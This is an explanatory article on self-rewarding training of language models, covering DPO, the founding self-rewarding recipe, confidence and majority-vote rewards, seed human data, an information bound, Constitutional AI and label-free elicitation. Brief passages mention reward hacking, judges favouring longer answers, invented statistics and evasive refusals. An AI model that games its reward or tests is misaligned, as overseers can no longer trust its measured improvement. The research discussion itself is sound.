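# Self-rewarding training of language models: its need for human data and its missing guarantees

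## What is self-rewarding training, and how does one round work?

Self-rewarding training is a way to improve a language model using rewards that the model gives its own answers. In each round, the model answers a set of prompts and grades the answers, and a training algorithm then shifts the model towards the answers with better grades. Rounds can be repeated without new labels from outside. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name and standard form.

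Expert labels are expensive, and once a model matches the people who supervise it, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, gives both as reasons for self-improvement and describes a goal in which "humans only bootstrap the system". Its definition of self-improvement allows outside helpers such as teacher models and automatic checkers, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. Self-rewarding training is the narrower case in which the model supplies the reward itself.

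### Preference pairs, RLHF and DPO

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and training changes those probabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes them to suit human judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$.

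The Bradley–Terry model uses these rewards to calculate the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the reward for $y_1$ is 2 points higher, it is about 88%.

In the last phase, reinforcement learning looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

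$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right).$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It grows as the trained model's answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so a model that moves far from the reference can get high but unreliable scores. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, whereas training on reward alone might lead the model to give a single high-scoring reply.

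Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution: multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the language model alone. For a single preference pair it is

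$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of that model from before the training began. The quantity $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. At the first step the two models are identical, $\Delta$ is zero, and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The parameter $\beta$ still sets how far the model should move. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of $y_w$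 against $y_l$ must grow about 3.5 billion-fold before $\sigma$ reaches 0.9. That is less drastic than it sounds: if each answer runs to 400 tokens (word pieces), a change of roughly 3% per token in both answers is enough.

Nothing in this loss depends on who marked the pair. A person can do it, or a stronger model, or the model in training.

### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues began with $M_0$, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They turned it into $M_1$ by supervised fine-tuning on a small amount of seed data (human-written or human-ranked examples of answering and grading). Each round then runs as follows.

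1. A language model writes a new prompt after reading eight example prompts. In the main experiments this was a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B. Filters drop prompts that are too similar to existing ones, have an unsuitable length or contain certain keywords.
2. The current model samples four different answers to the prompt.
3. The same model acts as judge. It reads an instruction to award up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, then writes a short justification and a score. Because these scores vary from one sample to the next, it grades each answer three times and the procedure takes the average.
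4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the procedure discards the pair.
5. DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, trains the current model on all the pairs of the round. The result answers, and judges, in the next round.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Answer A receives gradings of 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.67. Answer B receives 5, 4 and 5 (4.67), answer C receives 2, 3 and 2 (2.33), and answer D receives 4 each time. The highest-scoring answer, B, and the lowest, C, become the training pair, and A and D drop out. DPO then makes B more probable and C less so. It uses only the order of the two scores, so a gap of a third of a point would have produced the same training example. The update would also be the same if B were fluent but said that the sky reflects the sea, while C were clumsy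 but correct. The next model would then be a little more likely to give the wrong explanation, and no later step in the round would catch the error.

The method depends on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. Yuan and colleagues also tried leaving out the pairs and adding to the supervised training data 11,254 answers that the model had scored as perfect. The resulting model did no better than a baseline trained only on the human-written answers, winning 29% of head-to-head comparisons and losing 30%.

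### The founding experiment

Yuan and colleagues ran two DPO rounds. The first used 3,964 self-made pairs to turn $M_1$ into $M_2$, and the second used 6,942 to turn $M_2$ into $M_3$. They count three iterations because they include the supervised step that produced $M_1$. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts. The table shows the win rate on that test alongside other results from the same models.

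| Measure | $M_1$ (supervised only) | $M_2$ (one DPO round) | $M_3$ (two DPO rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench (multi-turn questions, out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
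| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

The gain in win rate is real, though limited in what it shows. GPT-4 also preferred $M_3$ to $M_2$ in 47.7% of direct comparisons and the reverse in 12.5%. In a small blind test on 50 instructions, rated by the researchers themselves, later models beat the supervised baseline by wider margins. The models' accuracy as judges, measured against human rankings, also rose.

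But average length more than doubled over the same two rounds, and automatic graders tend to favour longer answers, as Yuan and colleagues noted themselves. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, later ran a similar self-judging loop on Zephyr-7B, a smaller model that had already been through DPO on a dataset of preference pairs. The raw win rate rose from 10.71% to 17.89% in two rounds. After a statistical correction for length, it rose from 12.69% to 15.36% in the first round, then fell to 14.14% in the second. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the corrected rate rose in both rounds, from 18.20% to 21.80%, so length does not explain all of the improvement. Neither experiment repeats the original setting exactly, and I would treat the 20.44% as an upper estimate of how much the answers improved.

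The benchmark losses are small but fairly regular. Yuan and colleagues report results on nine standard tests, and scores on seven of them fell in both DPO rounds. They describe performance as roughly maintained and point out that the training prompts had little to do with these tests. Several of the tests also score the probability of fixed answer options rather than text the model writes. $M_3$ still beat the original pretrained model on GSM8K and Natural Questions. The AlpacaEval breakdown also shows little or no gain on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

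"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes its results as preliminary. The experiments used one base model and included no safety evaluation. The paper leaves open how much further rounds would help and whether reward hacking could occur, in which the measured reward rises without a gain in what it should measure. It says the improvement will probably level off in practice.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later applied the recipe to safety prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-5 as an outside grader. The average grade rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. They also note that, in the literature, the same recipe improves performance in some settings and causes sharp degradation or collapse in others.

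### Four sources of self-reward

In the loop above, the reward is a score that the model, acting as judge, writes after reading an answer. This kind of reward can cover any task for which someone can describe a good answer in words. DPO updates the same parameters that produce both the answers and the scores, so training the model to answer can also change how it judges. Other methods take the reward from different parts of the same model, and a finding about one method may not hold for the others.

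**The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model.** The DPO derivation can also be reversed to obtain a reward from a trained model. After training on human preference pairs, the quantity $\beta \log \left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ is a reward that measures how far preference training has raised the probability of an answer. Chen and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, computed this reward for each with a deduction for length, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 20.71% for Zephyr and 27.55% for the Llama 3 model, well above the self-judging loop on both.

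This reward requires an earlier round of DPO on preference data, and Chen and colleagues also mixed some of the original pairs back into later rounds. The reference model in each round is the model from the round before, so the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in one round but not how far it ends up from the starting point. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, and warned that a badly trained implicit reward can make the whole process collapse.

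**The model's own confidence.** *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces verdicts with a reward called self-certainty. This is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$ over an answer's tokens, where $p$ is the model's probability distribution for the next token and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Self-certainty is higher when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. For each problem the model produces seven solutions, and training favours those with more self-certainty than the rest of the group, subject to a KL penalty.

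Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, was trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without the answers, with its own confidence as the reward. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same training with correct answers as the reward. On a programming test, the confidence-trained model scored 15.3% and the answer-trained model scored 8.5%. So confidence can be a useful training signal, at least for a model and a subject where confident answers tend to be correct.

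**Majority vote among samples.** In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. The models were trained on each benchmark's own questions, without the solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, while that of Mistral-Nemo, a weaker starting model, fell from 0.8% to zero. Voting requires answers that a program can extract and compare, so it does not work for essays or advice.

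Drawing more samples makes the majority vote less subject to chance, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, a larger vote returns that wrong answer more reliably. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate sampling error from the majority's bias and conclude that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

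All four are intrinsic rewards in a broad sense, because they depend only on the model's probabilities, samples or verdicts. An external reward depends on something else, such as a human label or a program test. Authors classify these rewards differently, so it is easy to apply a theorem about one kind to another. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse confidence and voting rewards and exclude general self-rewarding methods such as that of Yuan and colleagues. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for what it calls a judge's self-reward, but defines that reward as $\log \pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)$, the log-probability of the answer under the current model. This measures confidence, so the guarantees do not cover a model that reads an answer and writes a score such as "4 out of 5".

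Some newer methods combine the two kinds of reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-writing agents mainly on whether their code passes its tests, and adds a bounded bonus based on the model's own comparisons of attempts with the same test outcome. The self-reward can rank one failed attempt above another, but whether an attempt failed still depends only on the tests.

### What the loop leaves open

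The design raises three separate questions: how much human data goes into $M_1$ and what breaks without it, whether the model's answer probabilities approach a limit over the rounds, and whether that limit is any good. Needing little human data does not guarantee a good limit, since a model trained by majority voting can use no new labels and still settle firmly on a wrong answer.

Testing whether alignment survives self-rewarding training requires setting a standard of behaviour in advance, such as refusing a certain class of requests, and checking after every round that the model still meets it. A rising win rate on everyday instructions does not show that it does. Nor does a proof that the rounds converge, unless the proof also shows that the model they converge to, and every model along the way, meets the standard.

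## What human data does it start from, and what does that data supply?

A self-rewarded round needs no new human labels, but people do a good deal of work before the first round. Yuan and colleagues correctly describe their seed data as small, but other human judgments entered their run less obviously, through the prompts, the grading instructions and two other language models.

### The human inputs to the founding run

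Llama 2 had already been pretrained on a vast amount of text written by people. The run used six other inputs that reflected human choices.

- 3,200 demonstrations, each a prompt with a human-written answer. They came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations. Yuan and colleagues took only opening turns in English, and only answers that annotators had ranked highest, so each demonstration carries a human preference as well as a human text.
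- 1,630 grading examples, made from Open Assistant prompts that had several ranked answers. The dataset has rankings but no written justifications or scores out of five. A model trained on the 3,200 demonstrations wrote those, and Yuan and colleagues kept an evaluation only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some examples with the most common score, because so many answers had received a 4.
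- Example prompts. Of the eight prompts that the prompt-writing model read each time, six came from the human demonstrations and two from earlier machine-written prompts.
- The rubric, in which the researchers set out what earns each of the five points.
- Llama 2-Chat 70B, which wrote the new prompts. Meta had already aligned this model, using over a million annotations.
- Anthropic's Claude 2, which helped to decide when training should stop. The researchers saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared its answers on 253 validation examples with those of the previous checkpoint.

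The run probably didn't need Llama 2-Chat to write prompts. When Yuan and colleagues asked $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ to write them, all three did so in 30 cases out of 30, although the later two often went on to answer their own prompts. Claude 2's role is harder to dismiss because, although it never labelled a training pair, it gave an outside assessment of answer quality during training. The founding experiment is therefore not quite a closed loop.

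$M_1$ was trained directly on the demonstrations and grading examples. In the DPO rounds, the demonstrations served only as examples for generating new prompts, which may have limited what the model could practise. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, MT-Bench scores rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for mathematics, code and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other categories. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the Open Assistant prompts, which contain little reasoning.

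### What the grading examples changed

Yuan and colleagues set aside 541 examples with human rankings to test the model as a judge. Their main measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model ranks two answers in the same order as people did.

| Agreement with human rankings | Demonstrations only | With grading examples ($M_1$) | After one self-rewarded round ($M_2$) | After two ($M_3$) |
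|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking correct | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

The grading examples raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarded rounds added another 3.0. Rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, rose by only 0.026 from the grading examples and by 0.070 from the rounds. The accuracy gains from the rounds are small for a test of this size, since the standard error would be around 1.7 points if the 541 examples gave about that many independent comparisons. But every measure in the table rose in the first self-rewarded round, so the model's judging probably did improve somewhat.

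The grading examples did not measurably improve the model's answers until the self-rewarding loop began. In direct comparisons before then, the model trained on both grading examples and demonstrations won 30.5% of the time, and the model trained on demonstrations alone won 30.9%.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without grading examples. The model did not always write its scores in the required format, and when it did, most were 4. Since the procedure discards ties, the first round produced only 541 preference pairs, compared with 3,964 in the main run, and the second produced 429, compared with 6,942. The models still improved on the supervised baseline in both rounds, but they fell far behind $M_2$ and $M_3$, and the gap widened.

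This is why Yuan and colleagues call the grading examples helpful but "not strictly necessary". A model that can follow instructions can already grade to some extent, so the loop runs without them. In this setting, though, the method lost most of its training data when the 1,630 examples were removed. The two runs differed in both the quality and the number of their labels, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The self-judging loop that Chen, Liu and colleagues ran on Zephyr and Llama 3 offers some further support for the claim that grading examples are not strictly necessary. It used none, because both models had already been through preference training and could follow the judging instructions.

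The wording of the rubric mattered even more than the grading examples. Yuan and colleagues also tested the demonstrations-only model with a rubric from earlier work, which used a five-point scale too but described each score as a separate category of answer. With this rubric, pairwise accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 65.1% for the rubric that adds up points. The rank correlation was −0.18, so the scores ran slightly against human opinion. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model found it hard to break a multiple-choice decision into smaller questions about quality. The model's parameters were the same under both rubrics, so the human-written instructions determined whether it was a usable judge.

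The experiment did not vary the number of demonstrations or grading examples. It shows that this amount of seed data was enough for two productive rounds, but not whether a tenth of it would have been enough.

### Other methods start from other data

Chen, Liu and colleagues call their implicit-reward method DICE. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model to prefer a dataset's answers to its own. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had a separate reward model label most of its own training data, then used that reward model to train a language model. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the original self-rewarding method to mathematics, where the model judges individual steps of a solution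 instead of whole answers.

| Method | Starting data | Source of the answers or labels | Tests of amount or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding recipe | 3,200 demonstrations and 1,630 grading examples | People, plus model-written gradings that match human rankings | With and without grading examples |
| DICE | A model trained on about 60,000 preference pairs, of which about 10,000 are available for reuse | GPT-4 | Share of old pairs in each round, from none to all |
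| SPIN | 50,000 prompts, each with one target answer | OpenAI models | 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 prompts |
| Self-evolved reward learning | 15% of the labels in four preference datasets, and the remaining answer pairs without labels | Human annotation in three datasets, GPT-4 in one | 15% of labels against 100% |
| Process-based self-rewarding | 28,889 worked solutions and about 4,170 judging examples | An existing mathematics dataset, OpenAI's o1 and a trained reward model | None |

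Some of the data described as human came from OpenAI's models. Chen, Liu and colleagues call the pairs behind DICE human preference data, and Huang and colleagues list the same dataset, UltraFeedback, among their human-labelled sources. But Chen, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-4 evaluated the answers in it. Chen, Deng and colleagues also call SPIN's target answers human, although the dialogues came from OpenAI's API. Human preferences shaped these labels and answers only through OpenAI's training of its models. The experiments show that self-training can start from the output of a strong, already aligned model, but they are weak evidence about how few human labels would be enough.

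DICE needs the most preference data before its first round. Its developers also found it useful to keep some of that data in later training, since a model trained only on its own pairs may keep reinforcing what it already favours and forget what it learned from the original pairs. With Zephyr-7B, an equal mixture of old and self-made pairs gave the best result over two rounds, although after one round its length-corrected win rate was only slightly higher than without old pairs (19.03% against 18.88%). Old pairs alone gave 13.40% after one round and 4.58% after two. The old pairs therefore seem to steady training on the new ones, but reusing them does not replace the need for new answers.

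The initial preference training also gave DICE a fairly good judge. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, its implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same dataset agreed 62.4% of the time, and a public one trained on 555,000 preferences agreed 65.6%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, so they can't be compared with the founding run's rates of agreement with humans.

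SPIN uses no grading. In every pair, the dataset's answer is the preferred one and the model's own answer is the rejected one, and a loss much like DPO's trains the model to tell them apart. Chen, Deng and colleagues give an example about how people in Southampton travel to work. In the dataset's answer, the respondent admits to having no current figures and names buses as the historical favourite. The starting model replied with exact percentages that it had probably made up. After one round of training, it gave a general description without percentages. The dataset's answer mainly taught the model a way of answering here, in particular not to invent statistics.

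Over four rounds, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. The first-round gain grew as the number of prompts increased from 14,000 to 50,000. By contrast, further supervised training on the full dataset of 200,000 dialogues added less than one point. SPIN relies on the dataset's answers being better than the model's. Once the two have the same distribution, the model can learn nothing more from the dataset, and Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits performance.

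Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring how many labels a judge needs. They trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset's labels and used it to score the remaining answer pairs. They then retrained it on the pairs it scored with the most confidence, first those with one clearly good and one clearly bad answer and later those with subtler differences. With Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for a reward model trained on all the labels. Across three models and four datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 7.88 points and ended an average of 0.3 points below that of full labelling.

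The saving is impressive, but the method still uses the unlabelled questions and answer pairs from the rest of the dataset. Full labelling was also easy to match in places. On the Stack Overflow data, Llama 3 reached 69.0% with either 15% of the labels or all of them, so the other 85% had added nothing. Huang and colleagues tested no smaller fraction, so the minimum is unknown. In their theoretical analysis, the seed labels must produce a first reward model that is right more than half the time. In every later round, the reward model must also be right more often than wrong on its confident predictions, which no amount of seed data guarantees by itself.

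Process-based self-rewarding depends most heavily on other models. To build the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues first trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on an existing dataset of labels for individual solution steps. The reward model picked out better and worse steps, and o1 compared them and explained its choice. The researchers kept a comparison only if o1's choice matched the reward model's and stayed the same when the order of the two steps was reversed. On 500 test comparisons made in the same way, the 7-billion-parameter self-rewarding model's accuracy as a judge rose from 57.2% to 92.8% after seeding, and was 92.2% after three rounds of self-rewarding. The 72-billion-parameter self-rewarding model scored 73.4%, 95.6% and 95.6% at the same three points.

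The self-rewarding rounds therefore did not improve judging in this case, but they did improve the solutions. The smaller model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 51.3% with seeding and then to 55.7% with self-rewarding. The larger model's average rose from 48.6% to 55.9% and then to 60.6%. Zhang and colleagues did not test different amounts of seed data, but they name the quality of the seeded model as a limitation and expect that more good examples might improve the results.

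According to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), many self-evolving methods still need demonstrations, labels, environment feedback or automatic checkers. The paper instead studies training from prompts alone.

### A limit on what the rounds can add

Information theory gives a general reason why the starting data matters. Let $H$ be the human preferences a developer wants the model to satisfy, $M_{\text{start}}$ the model before the first self-rewarded round, $E$ everything that enters from outside during the rounds, and $M_{\text{final}}$ the model after the last round. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits that learning $Y$ reveals about $X$. It is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and one bit if $X$ is a fair coin toss and $Y$ reveals the outcome.

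Suppose that human preferences can reach the final model only through the starting model and the outside inputs. The rounds may involve chance, for instance in which answers the model samples, but those random draws have nothing to do with $H$. Then

$$I(H; M_{\text{final}}) \le I(H; M_{\text{start}}, E).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result. The proof expands the information that all three objects together carry about $H$ in two ways:

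$$I(H; M_{\text{start}}, E) + I(H; M_{\text{final}} \mid M_{\text{start}}, E) = I(H; M_{\text{final}}) + I(H; M_{\text{start}}, E \mid M_{\text{final}}).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who already has the starting model and the outside inputs learns nothing more about $H$ from the final model. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so removing both terms leaves the inequality.

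Suppose, for example, that users in group A want one firm recommendation and users in group B want a neutral list of options. The developer will serve one of these groups, with equal probability, and neither the starting model nor any outside input depends on which one. $H$ is then a single bit, and the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. If the training run uses the same prompts, rubric and random numbers in both situations, every step is identical, and so is the final model. If that model gives firm recommendations 90% of the time, it satisfies group A 90% of the time and group B 10%, an average of 50%. More rounds might raise the 90% to 99%, but the average would still be 50%.

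Suppose one user from the actual group marks a preference pair, and the mark has an 80% chance of reflecting what the group wants. This supplies about 0.28 bits of information. A model that follows the mark has an 80% chance of suiting its users. If the model then grades 10,000 more pairs by the same standard, the probability stays at 80%, because all those grades derive from the one mark. Adding two independent marks of the same reliability and taking a majority vote would raise it to almost 90%.

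The term $E$ can include more than labels. Yuan and colleagues remark that prompts in a deployed system would ideally come from real users, and such prompts carry some information about what people want even if nobody rates an answer. $E$ can also include decisions about the training run, which can bring in small amounts of information about outside preferences even when the run uses no new labels. Choosing among eight checkpoints can convey at most three bits. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose between two values of DPO's $\beta$ by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, and each such choice conveys at most one bit.

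If nothing enters from outside, the inequality also applies from each round to the next, so a model can lose information about $H$ but cannot gain any. Lost information returns only if the developer brings back the original data. This is one reason to mix old preference pairs into later rounds, as DICE does.

The inequality limits information, but good performance also depends on how a model uses that information. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them still takes work. Similarly, a model may contain what it needs for a better answer and fail to use it. In the founding run, the same parameters gave 26.6% agreement with people under one rubric and 65.1% under the other, which shows how large the gap between having information and using it can be. The later rise from 78.7% to 81.7% without new rankings doesn't violate the bound either.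 Yuan and colleagues think their training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge, which fits the inequality well.

The number of bits in a label doesn't measure how useful the label is. A ranking of three answers has six possible orders, so it carries at most 2.6 bits. The rankings behind all 1,630 grading examples therefore carry at most about 4,200 bits, or half a kilobyte, yet adding those examples raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points. They probably worked by showing the model how to apply what it had learned in pretraining. The bound is loose where the pretraining text contains a lot of information about what people want, which gives self-training plenty to work with. It is tight for preferences that can't be inferred from the text, such as a policy adopted last week or the choice between groups A and B.

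## Can the human preference labels be removed?

Researchers who report improvement "without human data" may mean one of three things. "No new labels" means that nobody labeled anything after training began. "No preference labels" means that nobody ranked or scored answers at any stage, including when any helper model was trained. "No human information" means that nothing people wrote or chose shaped the result.

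The original self-rewarding run used no new labels, but it fails the other two tests because its seed data and its prompt-writing model both relied on human preferences. Every method that starts from a pretrained language model uses some human information, because people wrote the text the model learned from. Whether preference labels can be removed is a harder question, because the information bound in the previous section implies that people's preferences must then enter some other way.

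### Written principles in place of harmlessness labels

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, uses a short list of written principles instead of human labels of harmfulness to train a helpful assistant to be harmless (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The starting assistant had already been through RLHF on human judgments of helpfulness, and it often complied with dangerous requests.

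In the first stage, the assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times in all. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant first recommends an app, then revises its answer to explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

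In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, is given both answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that better fits the principle. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers serve as the label, so a close comparison might be labeled 60–40. Training then proceeds as in RLHF.

The original method removes human labels only for harmlessness. Its reward model learned from 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons of helpfulness, so more than two-fifths of its preference labels were human. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and all the helpfulness prompts, and the researchers wrote 16 principles for each stage and some worked examples.

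The principles also let the researchers correct the model during development. When some trained models became too harsh, or padded their replies with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote principles to discourage overreaction. Human feedback therefore still reached the model through edits to the principles.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison was uneven because the human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period, when workers tended to reward evasive refusals. The workers who compared the finished models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question, and Bai and colleagues suspect that these instructions lowered the scores of the models trained on human labels. The experiment is good evidence that written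 principles can replace harmlessness labels, but weaker evidence that machine labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

### Answers that are worse by construction

A developer can also get a preference label from how two answers were made. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trains a judge this way. Suppose a user asks for the causes of the French Revolution. A language model answers, then invents a similar request, perhaps for the consequences of the revolution, and writes a good answer to that. The second answer misses the original question, so the procedure labels it as worse without human input.

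The judge compares each pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. The researchers keep one comparison that reached the intended verdict and discard the pair if none did. They fine-tune the judge on the comparisons they keep, then use the improved judge to produce the next set. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model, Llama 3 70B Instruct.

After five iterations, accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same procedure with labels from HelpSteer2, a human-annotated dataset, reached 87.0%. Agreement with human judgments rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2's validation set, but only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench. One possible reason is that the synthetic pairs teach a judge to notice when an answer misses the request, whereas people often have to choose between two answers that both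 address it.

The method uses no new preference labels, but it still relies on earlier ones, because the model it starts from already reflects some human judgments. The judge began as an instruction-tuned model, and another instruction-tuned model, Mixtral, wrote the answer pairs and the first judgments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method needs a capable starting model that is "already reasonably aligned" with human preferences. The method also needs prompts, for which they used 20,582 requests from real chatbot users.

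### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues make the strongest case that preference labels are unnecessary in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They started from models that had only been pretrained, so earlier preference training could not have supplied the missing labels. They argue that a pretrained model already represents concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and that a developer only has to draw them out.

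Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that support one another. Each example $x_i$ is a claim, such as "answer A is more helpful and harmless than answer B", and its label $y_i$ is true or false. The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D).$$

Here $P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$ is the probability the pretrained model assigns to a label, given the claim and all the other labelled examples. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

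A search for predictable labels alone can succeed by giving every claim the same label, which is useless. In tests on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot answers, the search almost always ended this way without the consistency rule. But consistency alone does not determine the labels either. The paper gives the example of two claims, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", each paired with its reverse. Consistency requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. The model's understanding of "harmless", which comes from pretraining, makes the labelling that favours honesty and correct code the most likely.

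Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step.

1. It picks eight examples, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It chooses another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels. It can also return to an example it has already labelled, which lets it correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent alternatives and takes the one with the highest score.
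4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. With the published settings, ICM would accept a 5-point drop about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. The search needed two to four steps per example on average. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

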